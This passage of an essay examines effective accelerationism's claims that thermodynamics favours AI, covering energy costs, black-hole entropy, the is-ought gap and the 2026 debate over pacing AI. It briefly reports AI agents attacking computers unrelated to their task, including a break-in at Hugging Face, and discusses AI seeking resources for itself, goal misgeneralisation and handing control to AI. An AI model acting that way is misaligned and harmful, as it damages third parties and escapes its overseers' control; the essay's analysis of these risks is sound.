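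Both could be right, depending on what is scarce. At 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun, a computer could run at about a tenth of the temperature, so at Landauer's limit it could erase ten times as many bits per joule. But each square metre of its solar panels would receive 10,000 times less sunlight, so with the same panels it would erase only a thousandth as many bits per second. The cold site is therefore better for a machine with a fixed store of fuel, but worse for one that runs on sunlight. Lotka found the same difference between organisms that can enlarge their energy supply and organisms that cannot.

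### Cheaper answers and more of them

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at roughly 725-fold. The price of DNA sequencing fell only one-fourth as fast, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

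The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest soon after AI first reaches it. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the findings, says the cost falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Even the slower rate cuts the cost nearly fivefold in a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the figures for years before 2023 are extrapolations.

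These figures are prices, not measurements of energy, and a price can fall because chips become cheaper to make or a company accepts less profit. But a 725-fold fall would be hard without using much less computing, and therefore much less energy, per answer.

Total use can still rise. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper power found more uses. Economists now call this a rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. In the simplest model, use is proportional to p^−ε, where p is the price. Total spending is price times use, so

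total spending ∝ p^(1−ε).

The table shows what happens when the price falls 13-fold.

| Elasticity | Use afterwards | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 times as much | 40% lower |
| 1.0 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 22 times as much | 67% higher |

If the energy needed per answer falls in proportion to the price, total energy use changes in proportion to spending. A small difference in demand for AI therefore determines whether energy use rises or falls, and no entropy principle predicts that demand.

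So far, growth has easily outpaced savings. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Industry-wide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Some of this money buys better answers rather than more answers of the same quality. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. The forecast of rising energy use may well be right for AI over the next few years, but the evidence for it comes from commercial data rather than from the entropy principles.

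### A paper that predicts more dissipation and less

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, published in March 2026, tries to combine the entropy argument with the hope that AI will save energy. It argues that nature favours systems that maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, but also that AI could greatly reduce humanity's waste heat, by running an economy with less conflict, bureaucracy and error. Its basic equation is

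total dissipation = today's level − waste that AI eliminates + AI's own energy use.

The paper's most concrete example is shipping. According to the paper, finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 or so large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tonnes of fuel. A tonne of ship's fuel holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so if those figures are right, better routes could save thousands of times the energy used to compute them. But the paper gives no source for its figures, and many shipping companies already use software to plan routes around the weather.

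In the paper's hypothetical example for the whole economy, AI eliminates ten joules of waste for every joule it uses. If AI used an extra 200 gigawatts at that assumed ratio, it would eliminate 2 terawatts of waste, and humanity's total power use would fall from 20 terawatts to 18.2.

The spread of an AI that eliminates ten joules of heat for each joule it produces would be hard to reconcile with the claim that nature favours dissipation. If matter tends towards whatever dissipates most, such an AI should be at a disadvantage. If it spreads anyway, people must be adopting it for some other reason, such as saving money.

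The paper partly answers this by suggesting that dissipation would rebound if AI grew enough. AI's own growth could start to outweigh the savings once it manages about three times as much production as people do now, and could overheat the planet at about ten times. The paper offers both thresholds as illustrations, without data.

The paper describes four possible futures. Without AI, dissipation climbs until it destroys the planet's ecology. With AI, society could reinvest all the savings in growth and stay near today's level, keep some of the savings and stay below it, or expand to the planet's limit. The paper recommends staying near or below today's level, which it says would require careful control of how people reinvest the savings. So even on this account, the same physics allows energy use to rise, stay level or fall.

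### Will more intelligent systems spread?

The Notes claim that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they help organisations find and use resources. The Notes present this as a consequence of dissipative adaptation, but the reasoning is closer to Lotka's argument about natural selection and assumes that extra intelligence brings in more resources than it uses.

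More intelligence is often not an advantage. Competition favours enough intelligence for the task, and the right amount also depends on the resources it takes. A company that wants to sort customers' emails may get the same result from a cheap model as from one that costs hundreds of times more. Bacteria have no brains, yet they outweigh people by about a thousand to one.

The best evidence that AI will spread comes from that kind of comparison. AI answers are getting cheaper and better, and companies are buying enormous numbers of them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, but it also asked whether there would be enough work for them.

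Competition might also favour AI systems that seek resources for themselves, since resources and open options help with almost any goal. This argument is more worrying than the one in the Notes because it doesn't depend on the successful systems being good for anyone. Owners could help prevent this outcome, for example by limiting what their systems can acquire.

### Black holes and the "will of the universe"

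The Notes extend this forecast to the whole universe, claiming that it is biased towards greater and smarter civilisations. But a bias towards entropy would favour black holes far more than civilisations, which account for very little entropy by comparison.

The entropy of a black hole that does not rotate is

S = 4πGkM²/ħc,

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because entropy depends on the square of the mass, merging two black holes increases it. A black hole of three solar masses has an entropy of about 1.3 × 10^55 joules per kelvin. Two have 2.6 × 10^55 between them. If they merge without losing any mass, the result has twice the mass of either and four times the entropy, 5.2 × 10^55, so the merger adds 2.6 × 10^55.

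A civilisation that used 10^37 watts, comparable to the light of a galaxy, would produce the most entropy if it gave off all its waste heat at 2.7 K, about the temperature of empty space. It would then produce entropy at 3.7 × 10^36 watts per kelvin and would need about 220 billion years, 16 times the present age of the universe, to match the merger. Real mergers lose some mass as gravitational waves, but even if this one lost 5%, matching it would take about 180 billion years.

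If the civilisation steered the black holes apart to protect an inhabited planet, it would prevent more entropy than it could produce in many times the age of the universe, so total entropy would be higher without the civilisation.

Egan and Lineweaver calculated the entropy of the observable universe in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009). *Biocosmology* (2022) still uses their figure for black holes.

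| Component of the observable universe | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10^104 |
| Black holes left by stars | 5.9 × 10^97 |
| Light and other photons | 5.4 × 10^89 |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10^81 |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10^80 |

The first figure could be wrong by a factor of two without affecting the conclusion. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, report that turning all the matter in the universe into radiation at 3 K would increase the entropy of its photons by only about 1%. So even a civilisation that completely burned every star and planet would add less than one part in ten million billion to the universe's total entropy. Lineweaver and Egan describe life as a minor contributor to entropy even on Earth.

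Cosmologists have also proposed using entropy production to predict where intelligent life appears. Their causal entropic principle, which is unrelated to causal entropic forces, holds that observers are most likely to find themselves in universes that produce a lot of entropy. They counted dust warmed by starlight as the main source of entropy, so they expected life near stars, which is where we live.

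Maor, Kephart and colleagues object in *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) that this works only because it leaves out black holes. They estimate that growing black holes add about 10^90 k of entropy a year, while starlit dust adds only a few times 10^75 k. By the principle's logic, life should be concentrated around the largest black holes, but we live far from the centre of a galaxy whose central black hole is fairly small. They also point out that removing all the dust from the solar system would lower its entropy production but leave life on Earth almost unaffected.

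Even if entropy inside a black hole is out of reach and should not count, Maor and colleagues argue that merging black holes also send out gravitational waves, which by their estimate carry about 10^90 k of entropy a year away from the holes. Black holes also eventually evaporate, and Lineweaver and Egan expect them to turn into a thin gas of photons with even more entropy, in which nothing could live.

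### Which states can a system reach?

A better defence is that an entropy principle should compare only the states a system can reach. The Earth would have far more entropy as a black hole, but nothing on the planet can compress it that far. Life might still produce entropy quickly compared with other processes that are possible on Earth. Swenson's law includes this condition, since it refers only to available paths.

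This is a fair defence of a local principle, which black holes do not refute, but it doesn't support the cosmic forecast. Two black holes that already orbit each other can merge without help, and a civilisation could prevent the merger. The Notes also claim that the universe favours civilisations as such, not merely that a civilisation might be the best local option on some planets.

Even on Earth, the reply leaves most of the prediction to chemistry, engineering and politics, because they determine which states are reachable and how quickly. England's equation had a similar difficulty, since nobody can calculate its reversal term for a planet. Someone forecasting AI would have to estimate how soon engineers can build a given system and whether anyone will pay for it, and once they know that, the entropy principle adds little to the forecast.

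### Will AI without consciousness lose out?

The Notes try to reassure people who fear "zombie" AI, which is intelligent but has no experiences, by claiming that AI without consciousness would be at a disadvantage. Whether this claim is true matters because someone might accept machines one day taking over from people if the machines can enjoy their lives, but regard a universe of unconscious machines as a catastrophe. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called the claim "one central crux" of the disagreement.

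Suppose two AI systems run on identical chips, use the same power and give the same answers, but only one of them is conscious. Both release the same heat and customers cannot tell them apart, so neither has a thermodynamic or competitive advantage. Consciousness can give a system an advantage only if it changes what the system does or how much energy it needs.

Consciousness might help a mind, for example by letting it combine information from different senses or notice its own mistakes. Even then, the forecast is right only if no unconscious machine can do the same things as efficiently. Nobody has shown this, and there is no agreed test for machine consciousness that could be used to check it.

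If enough intelligence always brings consciousness, as the Notes also claim, highly intelligent zombies would never exist, and conscious systems would have no zombies to outcompete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, holds a similar view but doesn't base it on thermodynamics. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), he offers the opinion that self-awareness is "a natural dividend of increasing intelligence" and doubts that superintelligence could exist without consciousness. This view would reassure people who fear an unconscious future, but supporting it requires a theory of consciousness rather than an entropy principle.

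### Will AI replace people or merge with them?

The Notes predict that intelligence will stop being biological because most free energy lies beyond the solar system. Most free energy does lie there, and machines would probably survive the journey better than people. But machines could collect starlight elsewhere while people stayed on Earth, and total entropy production would be nearly the same as if people had disappeared. The forecast needs a reason why machines would displace or absorb people.

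The Notes compare AI to a new branch of the evolutionary tree and say that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared such branches. New branches do not always eliminate old ones. Bacteria, for example, still thrive about two billion years after more complex cells appeared. But many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived, so we can't use the comparison to predict whether humans will survive alongside AI.

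Merging with machines also requires that a machine be able to continue a person's mind. Whether that is possible depends on how brains produce thoughts and on what makes someone the same person over time, and dissipation has no bearing on either question.

It is easier to study whether AI can replace people at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six AI models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. This is evidence against complete replacement now, but it won't hold for long if the models keep improving. A company deciding whether to replace someone will compare the quality and cost of the work, and if these are equal, it has no reason to prefer the worker that produces more heat.

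### Forecasts from economics and engineering

People can make ambitious predictions about AI without any entropy principle. Economists have built models in which AI that matches human abilities raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Others estimate how quickly machines might multiply by comparing them to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Denain and Ho (2026) find both approaches incomplete in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. We can't tell from an economic growth rate which technologies people will have, and nobody knows whether fruit flies are a good analogy.

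Their essay in Epoch AI's newsletter is about claims that AI could soon build things like a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. They ask researchers to define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimate the time and resources needed to build that technology. They do not predict when this will happen.

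They give the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Hydrogen and oxygen can leave a rocket at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start with 12 times its final mass. If gunpowder leaves at 1 kilometre per second, the rocket must start with more than 70,000 times its final mass. This calculation rules out gunpowder and shows that hydrogen and oxygen could work. A principle that favoured dissipation would, if anything, favour the gunpowder rocket, because it would release far more heat for the same payload.

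For AI, Denain and Ho know of only one public estimate of this kind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that abundant robot workers could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. If the system started at one terawatt and doubled every month, after about 17 months it would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. It would then have to stop growing or expand into space, where Binder's doubling time might no longer apply. Critics can check each step of this estimate, which they can't do with a general tendency towards more entropy.

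Engineering forecasts can also be wrong, because a feasible project may never happen. Denain and Ho acknowledge that they picked successful examples, and that their method is better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. Still, the strongest case for an enormous increase in energy use comes from estimates like Binder's. That case depends on robots that can build more robots and on someone wanting the energy.

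### Can anyone stop it?

A participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that when people challenge e/acc's values, its supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. The prediction that resistance will fail is the boldest of the five forecasts. It requires that the universe tends towards more advanced AI and that this tendency is strong enough to overcome any law, treaty or change of mind.

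The second law only prevents total entropy from falling, so a country could ban new data centres without violating it. People have deliberately left energy unused before. Germany, for example, closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked and there was plenty of uranium to run them.

The case against central control in the Notes does not depend on entropy. But if society is too chaotic to control because nobody can predict it, a confident forecast of where it will end up is also doubtful. The forecast could still hold for averages, which are often predictable when details are not, as with climate and weather. But averages can also be easier to control, as when a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules.

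Other forecasters who expect very powerful AI think that human decisions will matter greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would face a rapid series of choices that are hard to reverse. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, in which AI becomes similarly godlike. In the first, developers race ahead and humanity probably loses control or dies out. In the second, governments delay AI, and powerful machines end up serving people. Programmable Mutter finds neither scenario convincing, but both are consistent with the laws of physics.

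Slowing AI might still be impossible in practice. Countries may not trust one another enough to hold back, and falling costs could eventually let small groups build systems that now require a giant company. But only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

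## Whether the direction of nature gives a reason to build or hasten AI

Suppose that every one of these forecasts were right, and that physics really did favour civilisations that use more energy and build more intelligent machines. Effective accelerationists would still have to explain why anyone should help. The Notes move straight from what the universe favours to what people should do:

- The universe tends towards greater intelligence and faster use of energy.
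- AI would further that tendency.
- Therefore people should hasten AI.

The direction of nature gives a reason to build or hasten AI only if people should promote whatever the universe tends towards. Thermodynamics doesn't show that they should, and few people would accept this as a general principle. For example, arteries tend to clog with age and stars tend to burn out, but nobody thinks we should speed up either process.

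### Is and ought

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers have since inferred that factual premises alone never establish a moral conclusion.

There are technical exceptions to the rule that facts alone can't imply an obligation. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid but useless, since it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. In 1964 John Searle tried to derive a real obligation from the fact that someone had said "I promise". Critics replied that he had assumed, without saying so, that people should keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, his argument gives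 us no obligation to follow the direction of nature, because nobody has promised to follow it.

Followers of Aristotle have a more promising way to get from facts about nature to reasons for action. A cactus in a bog is doing badly by a standard that comes from how cacti live, and perhaps facts about human life set similar standards for people. But those standards would give people reasons to live well as human beings, and so would count against hastening any technology that made human lives worse, however much energy it used.

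The phrase "will of the universe" makes the gap easy to miss, because we often have reason to do what someone else wants. But even Salthe did not claim that the universe wants anything. If it did, its wishes might be terrible, so we would have to judge them before carrying them out.

### Huxley's lecture of 1893

People had the same argument about Darwin's theory. In his May 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's chief defenders, argued against people who thought society should imitate natural selection and let the weak fail. Huxley accepted that evolution had produced human moral feelings, but said it had also produced cruelty and greed, so a thief follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does.

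He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew colder, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. The same warning applies to the claim in the Notes that higher forms of intelligence will win, because the AI systems that spread fastest might be good at copying themselves and at very little else.

Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process". That goes further than his argument, which gives us no more reason to oppose the direction of nature than to follow it. Some natural tendencies, such as parents' love for their children, are worth encouraging. A year later he made a better comparison, to a gardener who relies on sun and rain but pulls up the weeds.

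One objection to Huxley was that people are part of nature, so they cannot stand outside it and fight it. John Stuart Mill had already addressed this in an essay on the word "nature". *Thermodynamics Is Not the Ultimate Framework for Reality* (2025), a blog post, quotes his remark that "Art is as much Nature as anything else", where "art" means anything people make. In that sense, a data centre and a law against data centres are both natural, so advice to follow nature rules nothing out. If "nature" instead means what happens without human interference, building AI is about as unnatural as anything people do.

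### Does an inevitable process need help?

The argument also faces a dilemma. If nobody can resist the tendency towards advanced AI, nobody needs to help it along, just as someone falling off a ladder doesn't need to push towards the ground. If people can resist it, they have a choice, and they need a reason other than the tendency itself to choose AI.

Verdon could reply that the tendency works through human effort. Ancient philosophers discussed a similar puzzle about a sick man who reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that the man might be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. So inevitability does not make effort pointless. But the man calls the doctor because he wants to get well, and a prediction that he will recover does not give him that wish. Efforts to slow AI could equally be part of whatever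 is going to happen.

Another possibility is that the outcome is fixed and we can affect only when it happens. Accelerationists must then explain why sooner is better, because inevitability alone is not a reason to hasten something. Most people, for example, take the fact that they will die as a reason to use their time well, not as a reason to die sooner.

### Prudence and competition

It can still be prudent to go along with a strong tendency. The OpenAI employee roon, who had challenged Verdon's forecast, made a version of this point in a later argument about handing power to AI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) quotes him as saying that siding with the future "machine world" has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades.

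He may well be right about the past, since companies that bet on computing have done very well. But people who use a trend to reach a goal have already chosen the goal, and they have reason to resist the trend if it leads towards harm. Joining in can also help each company without helping everyone, just as each person who stands up at a concert sees better until everyone is standing. And the successes of the past few decades came entirely from machines that could not take control from the people who backed them.

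Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" suggests a harsher reason, that rivals will outcompete anyone who refuses. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Pam, 2025) quotes a Techdirt article that calls this a false inevitability and says the movement places it above human dignity. But the threat can be real, since a country that gave up AI while its enemies developed it might lose a war.

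Whether fear of defeat justifies speed depends on the conditions of the race. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two competitors. The model has four inputs: the gap between the competitors, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the AI, and how uncertain the competitors are that there is a prize at all. Depending on these inputs, both sides race, both pause, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Fear of defeat therefore supports acceleration in some cases and a treaty in others. In all of them, the reason to act comes from wanting to survive and from a guess about what the rival will do.

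### Growth for the sake of life and knowledge

Many people who like effective accelerationism probably value growth for what it makes possible. Energy runs hospitals and telescopes, and a civilisation spread across many stars could contain far more happy lives than the Earth can. This is a serious reason to want growth, but it makes energy a means to other ends, and it isn't clearly a reason to hurry.

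The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects this reasoning and criticises its supporters for not judging AI by the standard tools of other policy debates.

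Delay looks much worse if only people alive today count. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. On these assumptions, someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone could reasonably want to hurry, for reasons unrelated to entropy.

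### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Some critics think that effective accelerationists began with ordinary values and lost track of them. They compare the mistake to what AI researchers call inner misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with its designers' goal during training. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level, a program trained to collect it may learn to run right instead, and so run past the coin when it is moved.

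The critics suggest that something similar can happen to people. A health minister might notice that countries with more electricity have fewer child deaths, and start using electricity as a rough guide to child survival because it is easier to measure. This works well at first. But if she forgets why electricity mattered and treats it as the goal, she may approve a power station whose smoke kills more children than its electricity saves, and eventually dismiss concern for the children as sentimental.

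If this diagnosis is right, correcting the accelerationists' physics would not help much, because they would only be measuring more accurately something they never really valued. The diagnosis is partly speculation about other people's psychology, and it does not fit someone who sincerely valued entropy from the start. It does fit the way the Notes alternate between entropy and utility.

A committed accelerationist could reverse the comparison and argue that perhaps producing entropy was the original goal, and love and friendship are by-products that evolution gave us because they once helped our ancestors use more energy. But where a desire came from does not settle whether we should keep it. For example, a woman whose parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm is free to become a dentist.

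### Machine successors

Accelerationists have a better point when they say that a mind doesn't have to be made of flesh to matter. If a machine could suffer, its pain would presumably be as bad as the same pain in a person, and ignoring it because of what the machine is made of would be prejudice.

This is a claim about which beings count, and it does not imply that machines should replace people. A couple who adopt a child show that they don't care about shared genes, but they would still object if a stranger took their house. Someone who values machine minds as much as human ones also has to ask whether a particular successor feels anything and whether it cares about anything worthwhile.

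By December 2026, people inside the AI companies were openly arguing about whether to hand control to AI, which critics call "handoverism". Mowshowitz reports that the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject the idea, and that Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but thinks the only stable alternative anyone has is not building superintelligence. The participants disagree about human freedom and about how far anyone can trust a machine's values, and neither question would be easier to answer if a handover also sped up the use of energy.

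### Dalton's opposite conclusion

The philosopher Drew Dalton draws nearly the opposite moral from a similar physical picture. In his essay *Reality is evil*, he argues that philosophers should base ethics on thermodynamics. Because everything that exists wears down and helps destroy other things, he thinks existence itself is bad and acting well means resisting it. He gives medicine as an example of people working against nature.

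*Thermodynamics Is Not the Ultimate Framework for Reality* replies that beauty and morality are human ideas and not part of the definition of entropy. The same objection applies to the Notes. The paper's use of Mill is also fair, because a doctor who gives an antibiotic relies on chemistry as much as the bacteria do.

Dalton and Verdon could agree on every measurement of how fast living things use up energy and still disagree about whether to welcome it. One of them may be wrong, but to find out which, we would have to judge whether the good in life outweighs the suffering and loss. A better estimate of the Earth's entropy production would not help us judge that.

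### The dispute over pacing AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good way to reduce the danger. Accelerationists can dispute any of these claims without appealing to the direction of nature.

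In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the call to pace AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including in a break-in at the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

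Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that governments could block models they judged unsafe, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei still opposes a pause, because he wants AI's benefits and does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

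The writer Venkatesh Rao supports pacing from the accelerationist side. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), first posted on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about haste causing fumbles. The slogan makes sense if a bad accident would set AI back a long way. Nuclear power had such a setback in Italy, which voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its reactors. If an AI disaster would lead to a five-year ban, a six-month delay saves time on average as long as it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 10 percentage points.

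Others have argued that developing AI quickly makes progress smooth. A delay might, for instance, let computing power accumulate, so that progress jumps when the delay ends. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this argument among the common reasons for not slowing down, along with the idea that safety research works best just before dangerous systems arrive. Rao's case therefore depends on the kind of delay and what people do during it.

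Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that careful work by companies would be enough.

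People who oppose slowing down can reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports Ramez Naam's argument against this, which is that AI automates only short pieces of research and each advance takes more resources than the last. It also reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Both could be true, since AI can speed research up for a while before diminishing returns slow it down.

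ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether product liability could work instead, and how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Liability works well for harms a company can pay for, but it would do little to deter a disaster that bankrupted the company or left nobody to sue.

It would also be hard to check who has slowed down. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei's resident evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

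Verdon fears one company or government pulling ahead of everyone else more than he fears AI itself, so he sees regulation as part of the danger. Amodei fears a failure that spreads too fast for anyone to correct. If Verdon shared that fear, his theory might allow a waiting period, since "wait 60 days" is the kind of simple central instruction he accepts. He would find it harder to accept evaluators with the power to stop a model.
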